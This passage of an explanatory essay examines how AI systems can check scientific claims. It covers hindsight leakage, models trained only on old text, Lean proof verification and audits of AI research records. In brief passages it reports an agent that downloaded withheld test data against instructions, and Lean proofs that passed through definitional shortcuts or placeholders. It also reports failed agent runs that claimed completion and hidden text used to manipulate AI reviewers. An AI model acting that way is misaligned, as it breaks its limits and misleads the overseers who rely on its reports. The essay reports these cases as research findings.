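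Much of the error came from the few papers whose results differed most from the models' forecasts. A checker would most want help with these results, but a large gap between forecast and result could mean either that the study was wrong or that it had discovered something.

### Choosing what to replicate

*Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) suggests that a forecast made before anyone collects data can help researchers choose which claims to test and decide how many participants they need. The forecast also gives them a fixed standard for judging whether the result is surprising.

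Suppose a laboratory can afford to replicate 20 of 100 published claims and wants to find as many unreliable ones as possible. At the rates in the second round of the Challenge, about 9 of 20 randomly chosen claims would fail, compared with about 13 of the 20 lowest-rated claims. At the rates in the third round, the numbers would be about 11 and 14. The forecasts would add very little to the laboratory's costs.

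But 6 or 7 of those 20 low-rated claims would replicate, and the forecasts cannot show which ones. A low rating is at most a reason to doubt a claim. It doesn't identify a mistake that the authors could correct or dispute, and it may reflect only that similar papers have failed. A journal that retracted papers because of low ratings would retract many sound ones.

Even a real replication may not be enough to refute a claim if it is small. Vu and Faridani consider an economics experiment with a p-value of 0.05, which has a 16 per cent chance of reflecting an effect close to zero. A replication of the same size succeeds about 25 per cent of the time overall, and about 3 per cent of the time if the effect is close to zero. After a failure, the chance that the effect is close to zero is therefore

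0.16 × (1 − 0.03)/(1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.21,

which is hardly a change. A success would have reduced it to about 2 per cent. The replications that settled the argument over Bem's curtain experiment were much larger than the original.

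## How to test an AI on old cases without hindsight

A current language model may reject Blondlot's notes only because its training data included how the story of N-rays ended. Hindsight leakage, which economists call lookahead bias, is a model's use of later information when asked to judge as of an earlier date. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, tested for it with events that nobody could have predicted from the information supplied. They found it when models predicted election winners from candidates' biographies and business risks from companies' earnings calls.

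A fair test would use a model whose training data ends before the refutation. The leading models are all trained on more recent data, and the easiest remedy is to tell them to ignore the refutation and everything after it.

### Telling a model to forget

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested instructions of this kind. One told the model that its memory ended on 31 December of a given year and that it must assume it had never learned anything later, however obvious it seemed.

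*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such an instruction works. It gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from forecasting tournaments. About 200 had resolved before all of the models' cutoffs, and the rest after all of them. The models were told to use only knowledge from before 2023. If they had done so, they should have scored about equally well on both groups, but the instruction removed only 48 per cent of their advantage on events they could have read about. It removed 91 per cent for business questions and 33 per cent for politics, which Li and colleagues link to the heavy coverage of elections. Knowledge of N-rays would probably be hard to suppress for the same reason, since textbooks and popular histories have retold the story for decades.

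The later questions might have been harder. To check, Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from the last three months of 2024. GPT-5.1, whose training data ended that September, had a Brier score of 0.204 (lower is better). DeepSeek-V3.2, which has a later cutoff, scored 0.136, although it did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 on questions from after both cutoffs.

Reading a model's reasoning does not reveal whether hindsight has leaked in. Models trained to reason at length wrote explanations that were 98.8 per cent free of references to later events, yet they kept a larger advantage than the other models. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), prompts work worst when the later knowledge is only causally connected to the question. A model judging Blondlot might be quick to suspect the observer without ever mentioning Wood, because so much of what it has read about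 N-rays attributes them to observer error.

The leak is larger for some questions than for others. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models 3,000 questions from a prediction market without telling them to forget anything. The four Claude models scored about as well on events after their training cutoffs as on earlier ones. But prominent events were relatively easy when a model could have memorised them and relatively hard when it could not, so the leak may be larger for famous scientific errors.

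### Hiding later documents

Web search can also give an agent hindsight. Search engines can restrict results by date, but a page with an old date may contain text added later.

*OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 300 questions about recent events. One, GLM-5, scored 45 out of 100 without searching and 72 with a search limited by date. When another model also removed any result that seemed to contain later information, GLM-5 scored 56. Across the four models, this extra filter lowered scores by 13 to 16 points. Some of that drop came from losing legitimate information, because the filter discarded more than half of the results, including schedules and speculation from before the cutoff. In a separate check of 10,000 results that had passed both filters, 1.37 per cent still revealed events after the cutoff.

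A researcher can avoid live search by giving the agent a fixed set of old publications, but the choice of publications can still reveal the answer. If the set contains Blondlot's notes and two papers on the retina, the agent has received Lummer's idea along with the evidence for it. Complete volumes of several journals would be much safer, though even they reflect later interests to some extent, because people tend to preserve and scan what they still care about.

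### Models trained only on old text

The stricter solution is to use a model that has never seen the later text. Owain Evans, who named such models "vintage", suggested in *Vintage Large Language Models* that one trained only on text up to 1989 could show whether an AI would reinvent later ideas, such as the web.

The largest model in the table is talkie, trained on English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases from before 1931 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*). Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026, *A Language Model from 1913*) built TypewriterLM and compared it with other historical models, including GPT-1900, which Michael Hla trained on pre-1900 text for a physics experiment called Machina Mirabilis. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are words or pieces of words.

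| | talkie | TypewriterLM | GPT-1900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 13 billion | 7.24 billion | 3.29 billion |
| Training text | 260 billion tokens, up to 1930 | 54 billion tokens, 1700 to 1913 | Before 1900 |
| Events before the cutoff that it could describe and date | 34.5% | 6.2% | 5.6% |
| Events after the cutoff that it could describe, with or without the right year | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
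| Easy school-science questions answered correctly | 55.8% | 43.3% | 36.7% |

The low leakage rates are encouraging, but a model that can describe and date only 6 per cent of the events before its cutoff would not recall many later ones even if its training data included them. Luo and colleagues make the same point and found the most leakage in the two larger models. Talkie still knows some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany.

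Facts from after the cutoff can enter the training data through a wrong date in a catalogue or a modern introduction to an old book. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to publications that the catalogue had dated to the year their series began. The same error could affect scientific journals. Nature began in 1869, so a filter with this fault could let the 1904 volume, including Wood's letter, into a pre-1900 model's training data.

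Teaching a model to answer questions can also introduce modern ideas. Talkie's developers used Claude models to judge its answers and to hold practice conversations with it, and GPT-1900 learned from answers that a modern model wrote. Luo and colleagues were stricter, allowing TypewriterLM's practice answers to contain only words from an old source passage and a short list of common words such as "the".

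All three models are weak by current standards. Guessing would get about 25 per cent of the school-science questions right, and Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, gets 77 per cent. Poor transcription is part of the reason. Levine and colleagues found that models learn only 30 per cent as efficiently from ordinary machine transcriptions of old books as from human ones. Simple cleaning raises this to about 70 per cent. They estimated that more than a trillion tokens of historical text are available, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

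Talkie would struggle especially with the calculations. Given a few example programs, it could write only one-line programs and small variations on the examples. *talkie 1930 13b base hf*, the model's download page, says it can take in 2,048 tokens at a time. That might be enough for one of Blondlot's shorter notes, but not for Fleischmann and Pons's eight-page paper.

Talkie is also less accurate about its own period than modern models are. *Chronologic* (2026) gave the conversational version of talkie a score of 22.6 on questions of period knowledge, compared with 98.2 for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. Another modern model, Kimi K3, was better than talkie at writing text that fitted a requested date. A convincing old-fashioned style is therefore no evidence that a model has no information about later events.

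For recent claims, researchers can use point-in-time models, a series of models each with a slightly later training cutoff. Kelly, Malamud and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of dated web text, with a new version for every month from 2013 to 2024. These models perform almost as well as ordinary models of the same size, though they lag on several tests.

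### Matching the model to the case

| Claim | Training text should end by | Closest available model | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-rays | Early 1903 | GPT-1900 | Very weak, and tuned on modern answers |
| Polywater spectra | Early 1969 | A family of newspaper models with cutoffs from 1900 to 1963 | Only 110 million parameters |
| Cold fusion | Early March 1989 | None close to the date | The nearest earlier cutoff is 1963 |
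| Bem's precognition | 2010 | Families with yearly cutoffs from 2000 to 2024 | No more than 4 billion parameters |
| Ego depletion | 2013 | Monthly point-in-time models | No more than 4 billion parameters |
| A-Lab's materials | October 2023 | Qwen2.5 | The cutoff is approximate |

A model trained on text up to 1913 or 1930 is unsuitable for N-rays, because that text may include Wood's letter of September 1904 or the many articles that followed. TypewriterLM's training text may also include Blondlot's book, since almost 98 per cent of it comes from Harvard's library collections, and a Harvard medical library owns a copy of the 1905 English edition.

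A pre-1900 model could have read the retina research that Lummer used, since it dates from the 1890s. But the original papers were in German and GPT-1900 trained on English text, so it would have needed an English account of the ideas.

Talkie could not judge cold fusion because it knows only the physics of 1930. James Chadwick discovered the neutron in 1932, so Talkie could not compare the reported heat with the missing neutrons. The model families that Luo and colleagues list leave a gap between 1963 and 2000, which includes the main polywater dispute and the original argument over cold fusion. Somebody would have to train a new model for either case, using scientific journals from those decades, many of which are still under copyright.

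The A-Lab is the most practical case. According to *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Qwen2.5's training data ended in about October 2023, a month before the A-Lab's paper appeared. One version has 72 billion parameters, far more than any of the historical models. But its developers released it in September 2024 and do not guarantee that its training data excludes later text, so a researcher would first have to check whether the model could already describe the dispute.

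### Using a current model anyway

Another approach is to keep the strongest models but disguise the cases. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues restated landmark discoveries as puzzles without the usual technical terms, to test whether models could work out the solutions instead of recalling them. A researcher could similarly disguise a false finding by changing names, places and materials.

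Old cases are hard to disguise because the details that would let a model recognise them are often the ones it needs. Even without the author's name, a paper about invisible rays that make a faint glow brighter is recognisably about N-rays. Replacing the glow with a meter reading would remove the problem that Lummer identified. Cold fusion is even harder to disguise, because the argument about neutrons depends on the properties of deuterium.

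Researchers could prevent an agent from recognising old cases by inventing new ones. They could simulate some experiments with a real effect and others with only an artefact, then ask the agent to tell them apart. They would know the right answers, and the agent could not have memorised them. But the only literature on these experiments would be what the researchers wrote, so this would hardly test the agent's ability to check a claim against the literature. The simulations would also contain only errors that the researchers had thought of, while real experiments can go wrong in unexpected ways, as when a moving weight tilted Ramsey and Haseman's table.

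A third possibility is to record an agent's verdicts now on claims that people still dispute. For example, *Gatekeeping* (2026), a history of cold fusion, argues that scientists rushed to judgement. An agent could estimate today how likely the excess heat is to be real, and hindsight couldn't affect its answer. But the dispute has lasted 37 years, so researchers might wait a long time for a result. A model could also do well by repeating the majority opinion, which is usually right about old disputes. The method works better for claims that somebody is about to replicate, as in the Predicting Replicability Challenge.

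### A precedent from astronomy

*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) describes a procedure for testing whether an AI system's research questions anticipate later science. The system receives only papers from before a cutoff date and writes its questions, which nobody may edit afterwards. A separate program then searches a collection of later papers for the eight most relevant to each question. A judge uses those papers to decide whether scientists answered the question and whether they found its underlying assumption false.

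The first test used 2,512 papers on the atmospheres of distant planets, published through 2020, and 1,891 later ones. One of its ten questions concerned the planet HD 209458 b. An influential 2017 study had reported much less water there than a Sun-like composition would imply. The system identified that this conclusion rested on a single dataset, and its question was whether the shortage was real or came from assumptions in the analysis. By 2025, three independent studies had found a normal amount of water.

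The system picked out a doubtful result from published papers and proposed a way to check it, which is close to what an agent would have had to do with N-rays or polywater. But it used language models trained after 2020, and their training data could have included some of the later work. People also edited the questions before they were final.

Mao then ran larger tests with cutoffs from 2010 to 2024, including one period that began after the language model's training had ended. When the model wrote questions directly from sampled papers, later research answered 15 per cent of them and overturned the assumptions behind none. When a program first looked for conflicts between papers and the model only put them into words, later research answered 39 per cent of the questions and overturned the assumptions behind 13 per cent. The second method also did better in the period after the model's training,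 so the model's memory of later research does not explain the advantage.

The weakest part was the judging. Two people who labelled the same 90 items had an agreement of κ = 0.17, where

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>)/(1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>).

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is how often they agreed and *p*<sub>e</sub> is how often they would have agreed by chance. If they would agree by chance on 40 per cent of items, a κ of 0.17 means they agreed on only about half. The leading AI judges agreed with one another much more, with a κ of 0.60, which would have made the labels look far more reliable than they were. Mao's comparison between the two methods came out the same way with a different judge, but the percentages depend on who does the labelling. In August 2026 Mao also froze 200 new questions to score against papers from 2027 to 2030.

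### A feasible experiment

Nobody appears to have published a test of this kind on N-rays, polywater, cold fusion or any other case of pathological science. The nearest proposals concern true discoveries. For example, *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) suggests checking whether an AI system can independently rediscover known breakthroughs.

A researcher could test now whether an agent is relying on memory or on what it reads by giving it two versions of each old paper, one with a particular fault and one without it. An agent that rejects N-rays from memory will object to both versions, while one that reads carefully will object only to the version with the fault.

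The test would use 20 false claims and 20 true ones, matched by field and decade, and would favour obscure claims over famous ones. Selenic rays and magnetic rays, which *A Sense of Crisis* lists beside N-rays, would be good candidates if their original papers are detailed enough. For each false claim, the researcher would remove one fault from the paper. Blondlot's platinum wire seemed to brighten while his meter stayed still, so in the altered version the meter would move 60 divisions, showing that the wire had warmed by 4 degrees. For each true discovery, the researcher would add a fault. Röntgen's paper, for example, could report a control plate that darkened just as much with the tube switched off.

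The agent would also receive complete journal volumes from before the first published criticism, without modern introductions or catalogue notes. It could run code but not search the web. One editor would rewrite all 80 papers in the same plain style so that the alterations would not stand out.

The model would review each paper twice, once with its real names and once disguised, in a new session each time. In a separate session, it would try to identify the disguised paper. In another, it would review a short summary without the evidence, which would show how well it could do by recognising the topic. For comparison, physics and chemistry graduates who did not know the cases would review a sample of the papers.

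Before the test, specialists would write down the fault in each pair of papers. Two graders who did not know which version the agent had read would then decide whether it had identified that fault. They would also record whether it had named the specific mistake or only given a ground for doubt. The graders would first grade a practice set, and rewrite the grading instructions if they often disagreed. The invented numbers below show what the results might look like.

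| | Agent raises the objection when the fault is present | Agent raises it when the fault is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that history judged false | 80% | 50% |
| Claims that history judged true | 60% | 10% |

The effect of reading is the difference between the columns,

(80 + 60)/2 − (50 + 10)/2 = 40 percentage points,

and the effect of memory is the difference between the rows,

(80 + 50)/2 − (60 + 10)/2 = 30 percentage points.

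An agent that relied only on memory would score zero on the first measure. If the disguises worked, the second measure would shrink towards zero for the disguised papers. With 40 papers in each column, the standard error of the reading effect would be about 10 points, so the experiment could detect an effect of 20 points or more.

The agent could still use its memory to decide where to look. If it remembers Blondlot's mistakes, it might examine the meter readings first in both versions. The faults added to true discoveries guard against this, because nothing in the history of those discoveries points to the faults. In the example, the reading effect for these added faults is 50 points, which would show that the agent can find a fault without such a clue.

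**False alarms.** The right-hand column already shows one kind of false alarm, an objection to a fault that is no longer there. The researcher would also count how many of the 20 true discoveries, as originally published, received at least one serious objection that specialists rejected. A result of 2 in 20 would be promising but imprecise, since the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 32 per cent. Adding ordinary sound papers from the same journals could narrow that range with little extra work, because they need no altered versions.

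## Checking scientific claims made by AI systems

Hindsight is much less of a problem with new claims, because their outcomes can't be in a model's training data. But AI systems produce so many claims that checking them is difficult. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of agents a topic and told them to keep making progress. Within weeks the agents had written more notes, paper drafts and proofs than the two researchers could review. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but estimated that a full review would take months. The share of that review another AI system could do depends on the kind of claim.

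### Mathematical proofs

A reader can settle a mathematical claim without a laboratory because the proof contains all the evidence. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). One contained a sign error, and the other two relied on a construction that the error invalidated.

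About 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with code for Lean, a program that checks proofs, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematicians' blog. The three withdrawn manuscripts had no such code. A person or an AI system writes the proof as code. Lean's kernel, a small core program, then tests whether each step follows from the rules of logic, so a proof that depended on a wrong sign would fail.

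Writing proofs this way used to take years. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that the work on the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 person-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that AI had written a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem this way in 11 days.

A successful check guarantees that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. It does not guarantee that the statement means what the reader thinks it means, as Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor explain in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*. Xena gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem is that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. Lean counts zero as a natural number, so a careless translation is false, because

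0³ + 0³ = 0³.

Someone would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is too easy to prove is more dangerous. "Every even prime number above 2 is a perfect square" is true only because there are no such numbers. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a theorem in the theory of gases that Lean had accepted before a human reviewer noticed that it applied only to the zero function.

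In OpenAI's release, 290 theorems came with code, but the code for about 38 of them did not state the paper's main result. One manuscript contains a claimed proof of Lech's conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise.

Xena recommends checking four things: whether the Lean statement matches the written one, whether the code compiles, whether the proof uses only the stated axioms, and whether a second kernel accepts the proof. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* lists these checks and applies them to 26 proofs on its own website. All six kernels tested accepted all 26 proofs, but thirteen of the website's written descriptions claimed more than the code proved.

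The kernel can also contain mistakes. Until the developers fixed a bug in July 2026, a malicious program could have made Lean accept a false statement (The Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.2*, 2026). In September they fixed three more bugs of this general kind, which AI systems had helped to find (The Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.34.0*, 2026). A second kernel is useful because it probably has different bugs, although somebody could design a proof to exploit one in each.

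Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that an AI system can also change an argument while translating it into Lean, so the proof that Lean accepts may not be the one in the paper. They report such a mismatch in OpenAI's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down. If the theorem is stated correctly in Lean, it is true either way, but mathematicians who want to reuse the written argument still need to check that argument.

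A checker can therefore concentrate on the statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof. For example, the company Axiom's formal version of the classification of finite simple groups draws on more than 250,000 lines of code, but only about 5,600 of them contain the definitions that determine its meaning.

### Calculations and experiments

If a computational claim comes with published code and data, an agent can rerun the calculation. Huang's agents found most of their concerns by recalculating, but rerunning the same program also repeats any mistake in its setup.

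*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system of the same name. One of the system's tasks was to predict how mutations affect proteins. The researchers had held back some measurements to test the predictions, but the agent downloaded them despite instructions not to. Rerunning its program with the same files would have reproduced the results, including any unfair advantage. The researchers discovered the download because they had a record of everything the agent did. They then resumed the project from an earlier point with tighter controls.

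Checking claims about the physical world or about people eventually requires new observations, whether the author is a person or a machine. Raw data can reveal a great deal, as Carlisle's comparison of medical trials showed, but even a perfect record of an X-ray scan would not show which atoms are where in a crystal if X-rays cannot tell those atoms apart.

### How often AI researchers are wrong

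The table gives results that Gusev and Bernal Neira collected from other researchers' tests. The tests measured different things, so the rows are not comparable.

| Work by AI systems | Result |
|---|---|
| 71 Lean tasks attempted by a group of agents | 34 passed through a shortcut in a definition, without a real proof |
| 44 Lean proofs by one model that compiled | 19 relied on a placeholder that tells Lean to assume the result |
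| 200 proposed solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős | 63 were correct, and 13 meaningful |
| 97 complete scientific workflows | The best systems finished 20 |
| Reasoning during research tasks | About half of the records examined contained untested claims |

Lean can list the assumptions behind a proof, and this list shows whether a placeholder stands in for a missing step. The list does not show a shortcut in a definition, because the shortcut changes what the theorem means and the proof of that changed theorem is valid.

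An agent's report of success is poor evidence. In the study of scientific workflows, three quarters of the failed runs of Anthropic's Claude Code ended with a message that the work was complete.

Most of these results come from models that better ones have replaced. On Terminal-Bench Science, a set of 70 tasks from real research, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 10 per cent and the newer GPT-6 Astra scored 65 per cent. But fewer errors per paper may not reduce the total number of errors in the literature if the number of papers grows. If a field goes from 1,000 AI-written claims a year with 10 per cent false to 10,000 with 2 per cent false, the number of false claims rises from 100 to 200.

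### A record of every attempt

An AI system that works on a computer can save every search, program and abandoned idea. Human laboratories rarely keep such a complete record and even more rarely show it to outsiders.

AI companies do not always report their failed attempts either. When OpenAI released ten proofs in August 2026, the software developer Willison (2026) pointed out that it had not said how many other problems it had spent similar amounts on without success. In October OpenAI published more, including statistics on the problems attempted and ten summaries of the model's reasoning, according to its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) puts the number of problems attempted at about 4,000, so the model made progress on roughly one in eleven.

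Failed attempts do not make a proof any less valid, but they matter a lot for a statistical claim. If an agent tries 20 independent analyses of data that contain no effect, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5 per cent level is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

A reader who sees only the successful analysis has no way of knowing about the other 19.

Queen and colleagues measured how much a full record helps. They took 50 claims from a project in which DiscoveryAgent had classified variable stars, and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. They did this with five different selections of claims. An audit agent, an AI system that inspects another agent's work, then had to find the altered claims and cite evidence against them. The researchers scored it by

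*F*<sub>1</sub> = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*),

where *P* is the share of flagged claims that were false and *R* is the share of false claims that it flagged. A perfect score is 1.

The audit agent, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.965 with the full record and 0.268 with only the final report. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so the agent must have missed most of the false ones when it had only the report.

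The organisation of the record also affected which errors auditors caught. A report from Kosmos, a competing system, inflated a figure for data coverage from 44.3 to 58.7 per cent, and only three of six auditors noticed. The summary they consulted did not include the true figure, only a reference to the file that held it. In the record of an ordinary coding agent, the relevant evidence was scattered across several experiments, and all three auditors missed the removal of a warning that the same data had been used both to choose the best model and to evaluate it. This was another omission, a kind of error that AI reviewers also tend to miss in papers.

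Queen and colleagues then gave eight people an hour to find planted errors in a paper. Four had the paper and its code, and the other four also had the full record and an audit agent.

| | Paper and code | Also the record and an audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reported | 21 | 33 |
| Findings that matched a planted error | 1 | 14 |
| Different planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.5 |

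The groups were very small, but the difference was large. Some of the other findings may have been real errors that the researchers had not planted.

In both experiments, the false statements contradicted the record. An agent that makes a mistake and records it faithfully could pass this kind of audit. Queen and colleagues note that they did not measure whether the science was correct. Blondlot, for example, openly reported his motionless meter and failed photographs, so an auditor who compared his papers with his notebooks might have found nothing wrong.

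### Shared blind spots and retracted papers

An AI checker may miss a mistake for the same reason that the AI author made it. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a study in which nine AI judges agreed so often when they were wrong that the panel was worth about two independent votes. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, a standard formula gives the value of *n* judges as

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

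ρ must be about 0.44 for nine judges to be worth two votes. By the same formula, adding judges could never make the panel worth more than 1/0.44, or about 2.3 votes. Running the code or testing a new sample would add much more than a tenth judge would, because neither depends on what the models learned in training.

Human reviewers also miss errors. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite controlled trials in which reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors researchers had inserted in manuscripts. Mohammed Abouzaid, a Stanford mathematician who helped grade AI-written proofs, told Scientific American, in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, that the models made mistakes that nobody who understood the terms would make. A reviewer looking for typical human errors can easily miss these.

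Author and checker may also rely on the same biased literature. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, estimates that about 92 per cent of published psychology findings are positive, whereas about 36 per cent of a sample of 100 held up in replications. Chauhan argues that an AI system can widen this gap when it searches for papers, when it summarises them and when it grades its own ideas, and multiplies a factor for each step:

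1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2 ≈ 2.18.

These factors are assumptions based loosely on related research. Nobody measured them in a working AI scientist, so the result is only an illustration. Chauhan's example is more persuasive. An agent that looked for ways to improve self-control and found only the older papers could easily propose a programme based on ego depletion.

There is little direct evidence on how AI systems handle retracted papers. The AI Incident Database describes a test by Weikuan Gu, a medical researcher at the University of Tennessee, and his team. They asked ChatGPT, running on the now outdated GPT-4o, questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Its answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three.

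A current agent could check whether a journal has retracted a paper before relying on it. This would exclude more than a dozen of Wansink's papers, but not Bem's article on precognition, which the journal never retracted. It also wouldn't protect an agent from mistakes that nobody has found yet. Two OpenAI manuscripts relied on a third that nobody had withdrawn.

### Four requirements for AI authors

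A journal could accept an experimental claim from an AI system only if it came with a record of every run, the raw data, a consequence that readers could calculate and compare with a measurement, and a blinded test that the claim could fail. These requirements would go further than those in a recent declaration by mathematicians. Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* reports that the declaration asks researchers to disclose the tools they use, follow the principles of open science and remain responsible for correctness.

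The historical cases give some idea of how well the requirements would work.

| Requirement | What it would probably have exposed | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Every run | The experiments Bem abandoned, and Wansink's search through a failed study | Polywater's contamination, since dirty samples could occur in every run |
| Raw data | Whether the cold fusion cells had used as much heavy water as Fleischmann and Pons claimed | The error in N-rays, because the raw data were what the observers believed they saw |
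| A calculable consequence | Cold fusion's missing neutrons, Blondlot's overlapping fringes and the A-Lab's missing X-ray peak | The problems with precognition and ego depletion, which predict no exact number |
| A blinded test that could fail | The N-ray observers' inability to tell when the rays were present | A badly placed thermometer in a cold fusion cell |

Requiring authors to report every run works best when one author holds all the missing results. A complete record from one laboratory would have made little difference in the case of ego depletion, because any missing studies were probably spread among many researchers. An AI author could also run trial experiments on another system and leave them out of the record. To prevent this, the journal would have to require authors to register the project before it began or use a system whose records they could not edit.

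With Fleischmann and Pons's raw temperature and voltage records, critics could have repeated the heat calculation instead of estimating the missing values. But the records might not have revealed that one thermometer was in a warmer part of the liquid, because detecting that depended on measurements nobody had made.

A requirement to state a calculable consequence of a claim has to include measuring that consequence. If a journal had demanded the heavy-water test of polywater in 1969, the polymer theory could have failed before most of the papers about it appeared.

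A cold fusion cell that produced no excess heat could still have passed a blinded comparison of heavy and ordinary water because of the thermometer error that Meyerhof described. Blinding would not have fixed Bem's experiments either, because the participants already did not know where the picture would appear. The likely problem was how he chose which experiments to continue.

Researchers can blind an AI system more easily than a person. They can remove the labels from a set of measurements and give the unlabeled measurements to a new session with no memory of the earlier work. But they would have to keep the answers somewhere the system could not reach, as DiscoveryAgent's forbidden download shows.

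The A-Lab's central mistake with many of its materials was to call them new, and all four requirements together could have missed it. The journal would also need a list of the closest earlier reports, with an explanation of how the claim differs from each. Even that could fail if the search missed an earlier report. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a tool for checking whether mathematical results are new that found nothing when the earlier source was missing from the collections it searched.

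Strict requirements could also delay true discoveries. A journal that had insisted on a magnetic test of Bednorz and Müller's superconductor would have kept their result from the Tokyo group, which was able to do that test. A better policy would be to publish such a claim as provisional and name the missing test in the abstract.

### Letting AI choose what to test first

The argument for using AI checkers to rank claims is that someone has to choose which ones to test. Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 American and British scientists for *AI in Science* (2026). About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Checking also takes researchers' time. Gusev and Bernal Neira report from the same survey that 46 per cent of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of the time saved checking the output.

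An AI checker can read every claim waiting to be checked, which no committee could do. Its ratings are also somewhat informative, as the later rounds of the Predicting Replicability Challenge showed. It is more useful when it finds a specific mistake, because a person can often confirm the mistake in minutes and save the laboratory an experiment.

Ranking claims for testing can leave some of them permanently untested. If 100 claims arrive each month and a laboratory can test 20, the backlog grows by 80 a month, and a claim that the checker always places in the bottom half will never be tested. Unusual discoveries are the most likely to be left untested, because a checker that has learned from published work may rate an unfamiliar result as improbable.

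Passing the checker could also become easier than getting the science right. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite evidence that models favour their own output and that authors can manipulate the models with text hidden in a submission. An AI author that revises its papers until the checker approves them could learn to write convincing papers without making its claims any more likely to be true.

A laboratory that tested only highly ranked claims would not find out about the good ones it had rejected. It could reserve some tests for claims chosen at random. Suppose it used 16 of its 20 monthly tests for the claims that the checker thought most likely to be true, and picked the other four at random from the remaining 84. A low-ranked discovery would have a chance of

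4/84 ≈ 1 in 21

of being tested that month. This would rescue few discoveries, but after 25 months the laboratory would have tested 100 claims that the checker had ranked low. If 10 of them turned out to be true, it would know that the checker was passing over true claims at a rate of roughly 5 to 18 per cent of those it ranked low, and could decide whether to keep using it.

The order in which claims are tested should also depend on how long each test takes and what happens if the claim is wrong. A claim with a 5 per cent chance of being true may be worth testing first if the test takes an afternoon, and one with a 90 per cent chance may be just as urgent if doctors are about to change a treatment because of it.
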